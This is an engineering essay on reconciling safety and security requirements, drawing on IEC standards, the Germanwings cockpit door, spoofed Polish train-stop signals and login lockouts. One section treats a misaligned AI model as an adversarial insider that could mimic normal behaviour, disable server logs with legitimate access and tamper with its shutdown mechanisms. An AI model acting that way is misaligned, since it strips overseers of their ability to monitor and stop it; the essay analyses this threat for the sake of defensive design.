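# Conflicts between safety and security requirements when the controlled component may be adversarial

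## What do safety and security each require, and where do they collide?

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Safety engineers have traditionally focused on harm from accidents, such as those caused by worn parts, software mistakes or tired operators. Security is the protection of a system against deliberate attack or misuse. The two professions long worked separately because safety engineers assumed that their equipment had no connection to outside networks, or ran software too specialised for intruders. That assumption no longer holds, and Menon and Vidalis note in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that attacks on national infrastructure have shown how attractive safety-critical systems are as targets. Both professions now write requirements for the same equipment, and some of those requirements contradict each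 other. In co-engineering, engineers develop the two sets of requirements together and reconcile them.

### How a safety engineer thinks

A safety engineer starts from a hazard, a potential source of harm. The main international reference is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis might show that the brake has to act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade has to stop within one second. These requirements describe the safety function, the action that brings the machine to a safe state when danger arises. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable, such as a stationary blade with no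 power to the motor or, in some cases, an open valve on a pressure vessel (ILO Encyclopaedia).

A risk assessment then determines how reliable the safety function has to be. The required safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, rises with the severity of the possible injury (a bruised hand or an amputated one) and with how often workers lift the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and more rigorous engineering. In IEC's example, the blade's safety function must meet level 2, and that requirement applies to every component involved, from the switch on the cover to the brake.

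The same guide lists wrong specifications, random hardware faults, software errors, human error, temperature and voltage dips as possible causes of dangerous failures. It does not list attackers, and IEC states that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons. The current second edition, published in 2010, does take some account of security. In the draft scope of the third edition, IEC limits binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis phase and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for that edition.

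### How a security engineer thinks

Security requirements for industrial control systems are mostly found in IEC 62443, a series of standards. A security engineer starts from an asset, which is any physical or logical object of value to an organisation, and asks who might want to get at it and how. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on using safety and security standards together, gives the series' definitions. An attack is an assault that derives from an "intelligent threat". A countermeasure is an action, device, procedure or technique that reduces a threat, a vulnerability or an attack by prevention, by limiting the damage, or by discovering and reporting the problem.

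If the maker of the blade machine moves the interlock into a controller that technicians can reprogram over the factory network, the safety engineer's questions stay the same. But the security engineer now has an asset to protect (the interlock program), a threat (say, a dismissed employee who still has a password) and a choice of countermeasures, such as cancelling old accounts or requiring a physical key for any change.

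Safety and security requirements differ in how they can be checked. An inspector can test a safety requirement directly, for example by lifting a machine's cover and timing how long the blade takes to stop. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls security a negative requirement: nobody may make unauthorised use of the system. Proving this would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. A breach can also continue for months without visible signs, whereas an accident is usually obvious. An article on networked machinery by Amorim, Schneider and colleagues notes that safety measures can make the user part of the protection, while security measures treat the user as untrusted.

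### Why likelihood times consequence misleads

Safety and security engineers both usually define risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, R = p × c. Safety engineers assume that p and c are independent. For example, a relay fails at the same rate whether it protects an empty shed or a crowded platform.

An attacker reads the consequence first. Menon and Vidalis point out that a larger consequence, such as a large financial gain, can raise the attacker's motivation and with it the likelihood of an attack. So p is itself a function of c. Take a plant where a certain failure has a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and would cost 1 million euros, an expected loss of 1,000 euros a year. If the plant grows until the same failure would cost 10 million, the expected loss from accidents rises tenfold, to 10,000 euros. But if the failure is one that attackers can cause, and the bigger prize draws five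 times as many equally competent attempts, the chance rises to about 5 in 1,000 and the expected loss to about 50,000. In symbols, the extra risk from a small increase in consequence is p + c × p′(c), and the formula for accidents leaves out the second term. The same term works in the defender's favour when a design change lowers the stakes, since a poorer prize attracts fewer attempts. (None of this holds for every attacker. Some take whatever is easiest to break into.)

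Safety and security tools also calculate probabilities differently. A fault tree is a diagram of how small failures combine into a failure of the whole system, and an attack tree shows how the steps of an attack combine. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods that combine the two, describes how each tree handles a branch where either of two events is enough. If each event has a probability of 10%, the fault tree gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 19%, because either event may happen by chance. The attack tree takes the higher of the two values, here 10%, which makes sense if the attacker tries only one route.

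Redundancy also protects less well against an attacker than against random failures. Two independent safety channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million demands, but that figure is of little use when someone sets out to disable both. Two different designs are still harder to disable than two copies of one.

Researchers disagree about whether attack likelihood should be quantified at all. Amorim and colleagues hold that it cannot be measured meaningfully, partly because motives change over time. Several methods in the survey by Kolb and colleagues nevertheless compute attack probabilities, some from profiles of an attacker's skills and resources. Such a probability is useful for comparing two designs against the same imagined attacker, but it is not a frequency, as a relay's failure rate is.

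### Four ways the requirements can relate

Conflict is only one possibility. Kolb and colleagues use a scheme of four relations from an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues:

- Conditional dependency: one kind of requirement makes the other necessary. The interlock on the blade protects nobody if an intruder can rewrite its program, so the safety function needs access control.
- Mutual reinforcement: a measure for one purpose also serves the other. A cryptographic check on sensor messages exposes forged readings, and readings that electrical noise has garbled.
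- Antagonism: the requirements conflict, as with a door that traps people in a fire when locked and admits burglars when unlocked.
- Independence: there is no interaction. Heat-resistant insulation on a motor has no bearing on the encryption of the firm's order book.

The survey also gives a stricter definition of antagonism. Two undesirable events, A and B, are antagonistic with respect to a third event C if C brings about A and the absence of C brings about B. A tree needs a NOT-gate to express this, which ordinary fault trees and attack trees lack. The definition is also too strict for most real cases. For example, a locked door causes a safety failure only if there is also a fire. A looser version, which the survey gives for networks of conditional probabilities, fits better. Under this version, the two failures are antagonistic because locking the door makes a safety failure more likely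 and leaving it open makes a security failure more likely. Antagonism is then a matter of degree, and a designer can ask how much a given increase in one protection reduces the other. The methods of the time offered little help in answering that question. Among fourteen of them, Kolb and colleagues found none with a construct made specifically for safety-security interactions, and no new metrics for the trade-offs.

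### Where the conflicts turn up

Menon and Vidalis list where safety and security practices may clash at each stage of a system's life, from requirements to incident response. The table summarizes their taxonomy.

| Stage | Safety practice | Security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Diverse, redundant systems, so that no single failure is fatal | Doubt about redundancy, since an attacker can target every channel |
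| Requirements | Standards that do not recommend AI for the most critical systems | Monitoring tools that rely on AI |
| Development | As few changes to the development tools as possible | Regular patches to those tools |
| Design | Diverse components | Fewer suppliers, and so fewer points of attack |
| Design | Encryption only where it justifies the added complexity | Encryption of sensitive data as a matter of course |
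| Design | A known worst-case running time | Random delays that hide secret keys from anyone timing the computation |
| Operation | Renewed validation after each change | Continual patches and updates |
| Incident response | Gradual, controlled loss of function | Quarantine or immediate shutdown |
| Incident response | An end to the harm as soon as possible | Sometimes letting an attack run, to learn from it or to protect other assets |
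| Incident response | Open sharing of accident reports | Limits on disclosure while others remain vulnerable |
| Risk assessment | Fixed system boundaries and historical failure data | Shifting boundaries and little reliance on history |

Some of these conflicts are harder to resolve than others. The conflict over changes is hard to avoid because a safety assessment applies to a certified configuration, the exact version of hardware, software and settings that the assessors approved, and every patch produces a different version. The conflict over random delays is easier to resolve. An attacker can sometimes work out an encryption key from how long each computation takes, and a random delay disrupts that measurement, but a safety engineer has to show that the brake command always arrives in time. If the designer caps the delay and includes the cap in the worst-case timing, the system can meet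 both requirements, though it will run somewhat slower.

Safety and security rules seem to differ less on proportionality than Menon and Vidalis suggest. In British law, operators must reduce a safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any measure whose cost is not out of proportion to its benefit, whereas an organisation's own appetite for risk governs much of its security spending. In Menon and Vidalis's taxonomy, security rules carry no explicit requirement of proportionality, but they also report that operators of essential services must take measures that are "appropriate and proportionate".

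Menon and Vidalis note that an entry marks a possible conflict, which a particular system may not have. They propose defence in depth, or overlapping layers of protection, which both professions already recommend. Where a conflict forces a choice, the engineer favours either safety or security and adds a layer of protection for the other to compensate. The paper does not test this idea and leaves a case study for future work.

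### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

In safety engineering, a fail-safe device goes to the safe state when it fails. For example, a saw's blade stops if the wire to its switch breaks. In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" means that the system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. This is one of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Their reason was that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains and so exposes the error, while a bug in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed.

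The fail-safe default principle treats refusal as harmless. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, traces this to an unstated assumption that the purpose of a computer is to use information. A user who is denied a file is no worse off than before, but a pilot who is denied control of an aircraft may be in mortal danger. Massacci therefore asks whether "deny control" is a safe state for software that controls physical objects, and the answer depends on the object. Lock makers have long used "fail-secure" for a lock that stays locked when the power fails, and it is the better term for protection that stays closed on failure. Lockout, a security control's refusal of access or operation, is therefore fail-secure but may not be fail-safe.

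### Three kinds of untrustworthy component

So far the danger has come from a broken part or a hostile person. There are three reasons to distrust a component, and each requires a different remedy.

The controlled component may be faulty. A faulty sensor, for example, gives wrong readings, but the errors serve no purpose and are unrelated to the operators' efforts to catch them. Testing and redundancy work well against such faults.

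The component may be under an outsider's control. Its readings are then wrong in ways that suit the intruder, who can study the safeguards, imitate normal behaviour and wait for a good moment to act. Operators can still cut the connection and reload clean software to evict the intruder.

A component may also pursue goals of its own. The case considered here is an AI model whose training gave it goals its developers did not intend. Like a hijacked component, such a model could imitate normal behaviour and wait, if it were capable enough. But cutting its connections would not remove its goals, because they do not come from an outside controller, and reloading the same model would bring them back. The term "adversarial component" covers both kinds, since either may work against its operators.

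Security standards already have a category that comes close to this last case. IEC 62443 describes an inside attack as one by an entity that is authorised to use a system's resources but uses them in a way that whoever gave the authorisation did not approve. IEC evidently had people in mind, since the potential outside attackers in the same entry range from amateur pranksters to hostile governments. Saltzer and Schroeder were also thinking of people when they wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Yet the word "entity" also fits an AI model that has a password for maintaining a server and uses it to switch off the server's logs. The word "attack" fits less easily, because IEC defines an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security, and a sceptic can object that a model does nothing deliberately. The objection matters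 little to someone designing defences, who can see authorised access and unapproved use without a theory of the model's mind.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead separates safety from security by intent. Safety covers accidental and unintended behaviour, including software bugs and misaligned objectives, while security covers malicious actors, including insiders. Classing misaligned objectives as a safety problem makes some sense, because nobody attacked the system and the problem comes from how developers built and trained it, which is also theirs to fix.

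The scheme leaves out how strong a safeguard must be, and an example in the same paper shows why that matters. To protect a message against random noise, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. A checksum is useless against a person who alters messages on purpose, because that person can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A checksum also won't stop a model with goals of its own if the model can recompute it, even though the model did not come from an attacker. Lin and colleagues call for protecting emergency shutdown mechanisms against tampering, and compare this to protecting a building's fire suppression system. In a building, though, only people do the tampering, whereas an AI model may tamper with the mechanisms meant to control it. The model may also already hold authorised access within what IEC calls the security environment,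 the area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective.

The classification also affects how engineers estimate risk. An engineer who classifies misaligned objectives as a safety problem will tend to treat the likelihood of failure as a fixed property of the component and estimate it from past behaviour. But if the model is more likely to depart from its instructions when more is at stake for its goals, likelihood again depends on consequence, and a clean record on low-stakes tasks is weak evidence of how the model will behave on high-stakes ones.

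## When a system fails, should it release or lock?

The door that has to open in a fire and stay shut to burglars is the standard small example of a conflict between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues used it to compare the methods in their survey. A simple version needs a fault tree for the fire and an attack tree for the burglary:

```
FAULT TREE
Person trapped in a fire
└─ AND
   ├─ fire breaks out
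   └─ door is locked

ATTACK TREE
Burglar gets in
└─ OR
   ├─ burglar forces the locked door
   └─ AND
      ├─ burglar tries the handle
      └─ door is unlocked
         └─ OR
            ├─ someone forgot to lock it
            └─ fire alarm released it
               └─ OR
                  ├─ real fire
                  └─ burglar set off the alarm
```

In the fault tree, preventing either event is enough to keep people from being trapped. A lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds is the obvious remedy, but it adds the lowest branch of the attack tree, because a burglar can set off the alarm.

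Several methods combine the fault tree and the attack tree. One attaches an attack tree beneath an event in the fault tree, so that "the lock fails" can result from wear or from a crowbar. Kolb and colleagues point out that this method treats the system's failure as the attacker's goal, whereas many attackers cause a failure only as a step towards something else, as a burglar does with a fire alarm. Another method mixes failures and attacks freely under a single top event. Existing software can calculate the probability of that event, but the door's owner cannot use it to weigh fire against burglary because it combines the two. For that, the owner needs a separate frequency and loss for each outcome.

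### Which default costs less?

Suppose a shop has a back door with an electric lock, and the owner must decide whether the fire alarm should release it. In this invented example, a fire breaks out with people inside once in 1,000 years, and if the door stays locked, the loss is 1,000 units. If the alarm can release the door, one extra burglar gets in every ten years and takes goods worth 5 units.

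| Yearly expected loss | Door stays locked | Door releases |
|---|---|---|
| Burglars do not know about the alarm | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Burglars have learned to set it off | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

At first, releasing the door leads to lower expected losses than keeping it locked. The two options are equal at 0.2 burglaries a year. Once burglars learn to set off the alarm and successful burglaries rise to 0.4 a year, keeping the door locked leads to lower expected losses, even though the fire risk and the door have not changed.

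Unlike the frequency of fire, the frequency of burglary depends on what the owner decides. If the owner keeps the door locked during an alarm, burglars can no longer get in by setting off false alarms, and they stop trying. A few years later the records will show hardly any false alarms, and a new owner who reads them may conclude that releasing the door carries little risk.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. If fires break out three times in 1,000 years, locking leads to a loss of 3, and releasing leads to a smaller loss even when burglars know the trick. No shopkeeper could tell that frequency from the one assumed earlier by experience. The figures also treat one fatal fire as equal to 200 burglaries. Someone who rejects any such exchange rate will want the door to open in a fire whatever burglars do. Building rules generally reflect this priority by requiring that people can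 leave without a key, so the designer has to provide security another way.

A power cut forces the same choice without any alarm. An electromagnet that holds a door shut releases when the current stops, so it is fail-safe for the people behind the door. A spring bolt that needs current to draw it back stays locked, so it is fail-secure for the goods. A burglar who can cut the power can therefore open a door held by an electromagnet. Both terms depend on where the lock is fitted as well as how it works, since a spring bolt that could trap someone in a room would trap nobody on a cupboard.

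### Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, used one of these doors to keep the captain out. He waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend, and kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, published the official report in March 2016.

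The door had a bullet-resistant core and three electric locks. It could respond to a person outside in three ways:

- Normal request: a crew member enters a code, a buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second, and the pilots can check a camera picture before unlocking the door. If they do nothing, it stays locked.
- Emergency request: this is meant for pilots who may have passed out. A separate code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds.
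- Denial: a pilot moves a switch that keeps the door locked and disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can renew the five minutes at any time.

The cockpit door is built for security, but it is fail-safe in a power failure, when it unlocks but stays closed. It also unlocks eventually if nobody in the cockpit responds, because the designers took silence to mean that the pilots were incapacitated. If a pilot refuses entry, the door stays locked, because the designers assumed that the pilot was competent and had perhaps seen a hijacker on the camera. They made no provision for a pilot who refuses because he intends to crash.

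Requests from the keypad and the cabin telephone had no effect. The cockpit voice recorder picked up what sounded like violent blows on the door on five occasions, the first 96 seconds before impact, but the door held, as its designers intended.

BEA traced the problem to regulators' assumption that security threats would come from outside the cockpit, whereas the adversary in this case was an authorised insider. When regulators refined the rules for reinforced doors, they considered sudden loss of cabin pressure, incapacitated pilots and access after a crash, and they judged a terrorist attack more threatening than a pilot's suicide. BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides".

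The investigators also collected earlier cases. In the crash of a Mozambican airliner in 2013, the recorder likewise picked up repeated knocking and calls from someone trying to get into the cockpit. But one case supports locking the door. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas became incoherent and left the cockpit for the lavatory. The first officer called in an off-duty captain to help. The sick captain then tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Amarillo. If the people inside had been unable to override the code, he might have returned to the controls.

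Aviation medicine accepts a yearly risk of about 1% that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because a colleague can take over. That reasoning fails if the colleague is locked out of the cockpit or the sick pilot is acting deliberately. For mental disorders that could lead a pilot to crash deliberately, BEA suggested a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01%, but conceded that it might be difficult to reach.

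### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. Euronews (2015) reported that some airlines already kept two people in the cockpit but that Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not. In practice, a flight attendant enters when a pilot leaves and can open the door from the inside. BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking, but did not expect the rule to remove the risk. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground with the co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people.

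The rule also puts another person on the flight deck, the area the door protects. An EASA task force examined this risk and found no reported incident caused by cabin crew there, even though airlines in many countries had followed the practice for years. In July 2015 it recommended keeping the rule and reviewing its benefits after a year. Some airlines added security screening for the attendants or excluded temporary staff from the task. A German task force also concluded that the rule increased safety, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested it could be abolished.

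In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation that two people be in the cockpit at all times, letting each airline decide based on its own risk assessment, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. The argument for relaxing it is that the rule protects against a very rare kind of pilot, but brings another person into the cockpit and more traffic through the door at every toilet break. A year of experience could show whether the rule caused trouble, but hardly whether it prevented a suicide, because such crashes are years apart.

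### Stopping as the attacker's goal

Engineers often choose a stop as the safe state because a stopped machine, unlike an open door, seems to expose nothing. But stopping causes losses, and some people want to inflict them on others. A stop triggered when no real danger exists is called a spurious trip. Faults cause spurious trips by accident, and an attacker can cause them at will if the stop command is easy to imitate.

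Polish railways use an analogue radio signal, radio-stop, to halt nearby trains in an emergency. Receivers cannot verify that the sender is a railway employee. In late August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals stopped 25 more trains in four regions. Reuters (2023) reported that police had arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer.

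Poland's rail regulator had already described this abuse in its report for 2018. It said the people who misuse the signal include thieves who stop freight trains to steal fuel and crushed stone, much as the burglar uses the fire alarm. *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report on railway crisis management by Poland's supreme audit office (NIK), gives yearly totals.

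| Period | Unauthorised stop signals | Total delay (minutes) | Delay per signal (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

The delays from the false stop signals in the table are small for a railway. On 17 March 2022, a supplier's software update accidentally caused date errors in the computers that control signals and points. Trains lost 128,579 minutes in total, about 30 times the delay from all the false stop signals combined.

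Whether the false stops were dangerous is disputed. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, told reporters in 2023 that passengers had not been in danger, because radio-stop does not affect the equipment that controls traffic. But NIK found that the company had added false stop signals to its register of hazards. In April 2025 the Internal Security Agency (ABW) announced the arrest of a man who had spent more than a year stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław. According to ABW (2025), he had created a risk of a large-scale disaster, but the agency did not explain how one would have happened. A train standing on an open line behind a red signal is probably safe, but this is less clear for a train that brakes hard without warning or stops where passengers cannot easily get out.

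PKP PLK kept the signal in service. In a statement carried by Radio Kraków, the company's president argued that it had prevented many dangerous events. The audit figures support keeping it. They come to about 19 hours of delay a year across the whole network, and a single collision that a stop signal would have prevented could easily do more harm. If a more secure signal caused even a few genuine alarms to fail, the railway could lose more in safety than it gained in punctuality. This reasoning applies only while false stops are a nuisance, and not if someone uses them to halt trains across the country during a war.

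The remedies have been slow. The president put the cost of replacing analogue radios with digital ones at about 200 million zloty, most of it for the train companies. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a version of the signal that is harder for outsiders to imitate. The analogue system can be switched off completely only after the digital network, GSM-R, is running. That project covers 13,800 km of line, and the ministry could give no completion date. The first sections opened in December 2025, and more were added in early 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 km, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). The company expects the new system to greatly reduce the risk of false alarms on those lines.

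A weakness in American trains could have worse effects. A device at the rear of the train exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed that the radio link does not properly authenticate the sender (CVE-2025-1727). According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could cause a sudden stop or induce brake failure. An attacker who induced brake failure would keep the train from reaching its safe state, which is to be stopped, rather than force the train into it.

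CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness by September 2025, and it cannot be exploited over the internet. But the weakness affects every version of the protocol, and several manufacturers build equipment to it, so no single company can fix it. Siemens, one of them, said that no software fix was planned. The Association of American Railroads is working on replacement equipment and protocols. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* states in its headline that the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. CISA's general advice, which includes firewalls and virtual private networks, does little to protect a radio link that an attacker can reach from beside the track.

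Authentication would make false commands harder to send in both countries, but a lost key or an incompatible radio could then block a genuine stop command. Commands that stop an AI model have the same problem.

### Ways to reconcile the two, and their limits

Some conflicts come from the way people write requirements. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) uses car brakes to show that separate safety and security analyses can produce requirements that no design can satisfy together. The same problem arises if a door must open when the alarm sounds and must also admit nobody without a key. Engineers usually resolve the contradiction by narrowing one requirement.

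#### Separate defaults

A push bar gives a door a different default in each direction. People inside can always leave, while people outside need a key. This removes most of the conflict in the shop, though a thief who hides there until closing time can also leave with the goods. The cockpit door is similar. Pilots can always open it with a handle, and if it jams they can get out through a hatch that opens only from their side. The arrangement depends on knowing which side the danger will be on. On the Germanwings flight, the danger was inside the cockpit, and the door kept out the people who needed to get in.

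Defaults can also differ by function. Anyone in a factory can press an emergency stop button, but restarting the machine may require a key. The key prevents an outsider from restarting the machine dangerously, but it does not prevent malicious stops, such as those on the Polish railways.

#### Delayed release

A delay before a door unlocks gives somebody time to check why a person wants it open. Some shops have exit doors that open about 15 seconds after a person pushes them, which gives staff a chance to catch a thief. Since 15 seconds is a long time in a fire, the fire alarm usually cancels the delay, but a thief who knows this can set off the alarm.

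The 15-second delay on the cockpit door gives the pilots a chance to refuse entry. This works well when the pilot is unconscious and cannot refuse, but it doesn't help against a hostile pilot, who can refuse however long the delay is.

#### Local manual override

A key kept in a box for the fire brigade, or a handle behind glass, works without power or a network. It also limits an attacker, who has to visit each door in person rather than opening many remotely.

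It is hard to decide who should have final control over a lock. An override on the cabin side of the cockpit door might have saved the Germanwings flight, but it might have let the JetBlue captain back in. It would also give hijackers a reason to threaten the crew. Euronews noted that critics already had this worry about the existing keypad codes. Industrial plant operators face a similar problem when a login lockout keeps them from the controls in an emergency.

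#### A second barrier

If the main door has to release, a second barrier can still protect what is inside. If the shopkeeper moves the valuables behind an inner door that stops three burglars out of four, the yearly loss from releasing the outer door is 0.4 × ¼ × 5 = 0.5, even if burglars know about the alarm. This is again less than the loss from locking it. A second exit favours locking instead. If it saves everyone in nine fires out of ten, the yearly loss from keeping the back door locked falls from 1 to 0.1, which is less than the loss from releasing it even when burglars do not know about the alarm.

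Both calculations assume that the extra protection fails independently of the door. If the fire alarm also releases the inner door, one false alarm opens both doors, and the loss from releasing returns to 2.

A second barrier protects the cockpit only if the attacker is outside it. One airline that BEA contacted closes a panel across the front of the cabin when a pilot goes to the toilet, to stop passengers from rushing the cockpit. BEA concluded that this would not have prevented the Germanwings crash, because the pilot left in the cockpit could still have locked the main door. The German task force wanted manufacturers to consider putting a toilet inside the protected area of new aircraft. That would keep both pilots on the same side of the reinforced door, although one would still be alone at the controls for a few minutes.

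## May a security control keep an operator out in an emergency?

A login screen can shut out the person needed at the controls, as the cockpit door did. Suppose pressure is rising in a chemical reactor and the operator wants to open a vent from her screen. She mistypes her password five times, and the system locks her account for 15 minutes. If the reactor reaches its pressure limit in 10 minutes, she gets back in too late. She has lost what security engineers call availability, the ability of authorised people to use a system when they need it.

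Lockout is meant to stop password guessing. In a hypothetical example, the password is a four-digit PIN and an attacker can try one PIN a second. Without a lockout, the attacker can try all 10,000 PINs in under three hours. With a 15-minute lock after every five wrong attempts, the attacker can make only 480 attempts a day, so trying them all takes about three weeks. But the same attacker can enter five wrong PINs every 15 minutes and keep the operator locked out continuously. The lockout makes guessing 180 times slower. Adding two random characters to the PIN instead of the lockout, each chosen from 36 letters and digits, would make guessing 1,296 times slower without letting outsiders lock the operator out, though the operator would have more to type during an alarm.

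Many plants also have an automatic safety function, such as a relief valve, that needs no password and so still works during a lockout. Locking the operator out still removes a layer of protection, because an operator may recognise a fault that the designers of the safety function did not foresee.

### The essential-functions rule

The main industrial rule on this conflict is in IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), usually cited as IEC 62443-3-3. In its introduction, IEC advises that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that office IT security, as companies often deploy it, can cause such a loss. Each plant has to work out which functions are essential. A temporary loss of engineering support, for example, may be acceptable.

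ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry guide to the series, lists three essential functions: the automatic safety function, the control function, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. In a system that needs high availability, security measures must not impair these functions unless a risk assessment supports it. The guide gives three consequences for designers:

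- Access control must not prevent an essential function from operating.
- Essential functions must continue if a firewall closes and cuts a zone off from the rest of the network. (A zone is a group of equipment with common security needs, and engineers call the cut-off condition island mode.)
- An attack that floods the network must not prevent the safety functions from acting.

The first of these rules out the lockout in the reactor example, at least if the operator has no other way to open the vent. The second has a less obvious effect on plants whose night shift works from another site. When the firewall closes, the remote operators can no longer see or control the plant, so it needs local staff or automatic control that can manage without them.

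The exception for risk assessments is a weak point. An assessor can justify almost any control if they underestimate how often operators will need to act quickly or how readily attackers will trigger a lockout.

A draft from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, deals with login limits more directly. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) is a proposed amendment to the part of the series that covers individual components, intended to align it with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. CENELEC calls it essential that authentication does not prevent local emergency actions, and recommends against automatic lockout where operators have to respond immediately. The draft also allows plant owners to switch off the login on equipment in a physically access-controlled area and rely on the control of entry to that area instead.

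But the advice against lockout is only guidance. The binding text requires every component with a login to enforce a "reasonable or configurable" limit on wrong attempts. A manufacturer could apparently comply with a limit that the plant owner cannot change, even on a console that operators need in an emergency.

### How NIST lets plants adjust login limits

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 revision 3, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes limits on failed logins in its standard set of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. If a control would harm performance, safety or reliability, an organisation may replace it with a compensating control that gives comparable protection. The organisation must then record why it could not use the original, how the alternative protects the system, and what risk remains.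 NIST does not regard this as a waiver. Organisations can also remove ("tailor out") a control that leaves values for them to fill in, which has the same effect as entering "none".

NIST's rules on failed logins offer several alternatives to a full lockout. A system can delay the next attempt or notify an administrator, according to CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces one of these rules. Where an organisation drops lockout to preserve availability, NIST suggests a combination of other defences. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, these include accepting logins only from certain network addresses and checking the user's device or location, or the time of day.

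NIST's advice on when a lockout should end is less consistent. In the first of these texts, most lockouts are temporary because attackers could otherwise use them to deny service. The second generally does not permit automatic unlocking, although operational needs may justify an exception. A plant that runs day and night has a strong case for one.

A practical compromise is to notify an administrator of failed logins at the control room console and to trigger a lockout only for failed logins from elsewhere. This works only if the system counts the two separately. If both share an account and a counter, five wrong guesses from another country also lock the console.

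No analysis will anticipate every clash. In Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), the columnist Ian Verhappen argues that every organisation needs a default for unforeseen problems in the middle of the night, when operators cannot call anyone for a decision. The default can be to put safety first and rely on network zones to contain an intruder, to put security first and accept a probable outage, or to have an operator take over manually. Verhappen chooses safety, but that choice depends on having well-designed zones in place before the emergency.

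NERC, the North American grid reliability body, has considered a similar default for physical access. Its draft *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2022) concludes that, in certain exceptional circumstances, utilities cannot require background risk assessments of first responders before letting them in unescorted. However, unlike a firefighter at a burning substation, a stranger who logs in remotely during an emergency is not visible to everyone on site.

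### A heart implant and a doctor without credentials

Doctors use an external reader to check a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator and change its settings by radio. The patient's own clinic can hold a key, but a doctor in an emergency room abroad has none, and the patient may be unconscious.

*IMDfence* (2020), a proposed security protocol for implants, starts from the principle that patient safety always outweighs device security. If an implant dropped its security in emergencies, an attacker could get in by falsely triggering its emergency mode. The implant therefore has to distinguish an emergency from ordinary access without the patient's help. Paramedics are also unlikely to know the make and model in advance, and a doctor with the wrong manufacturer's reader could not access the implant however lenient its security was, so manufacturers would need a common standard. According to *IMDfence*,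 no commercial implant offered true emergency access at the time.

#### Access by proximity

The simplest proposal is the "touch-to-access" principle, which lets someone access the implant only if they stay very near the patient for a prolonged period (*Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices*, 2019). This protects against attackers at a distance, but it relies on patients refusing physical contact with people they do not trust, which an unconscious patient cannot do.

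*POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) raises two other objections to proximity checks. They lack provable security, so new attack techniques may defeat them, and they cannot give different people different privileges. A nurse who only needs to read the battery level gets the same rights as a cardiologist who changes the therapy. The paper proposes using the patient's iris as the emergency key instead. This works even if the patient is unconscious, and the doctor needs no earlier relationship with the patient. But an eye injury could make the iris unreadable, and a patient cannot replace an iris if someone copies its pattern.

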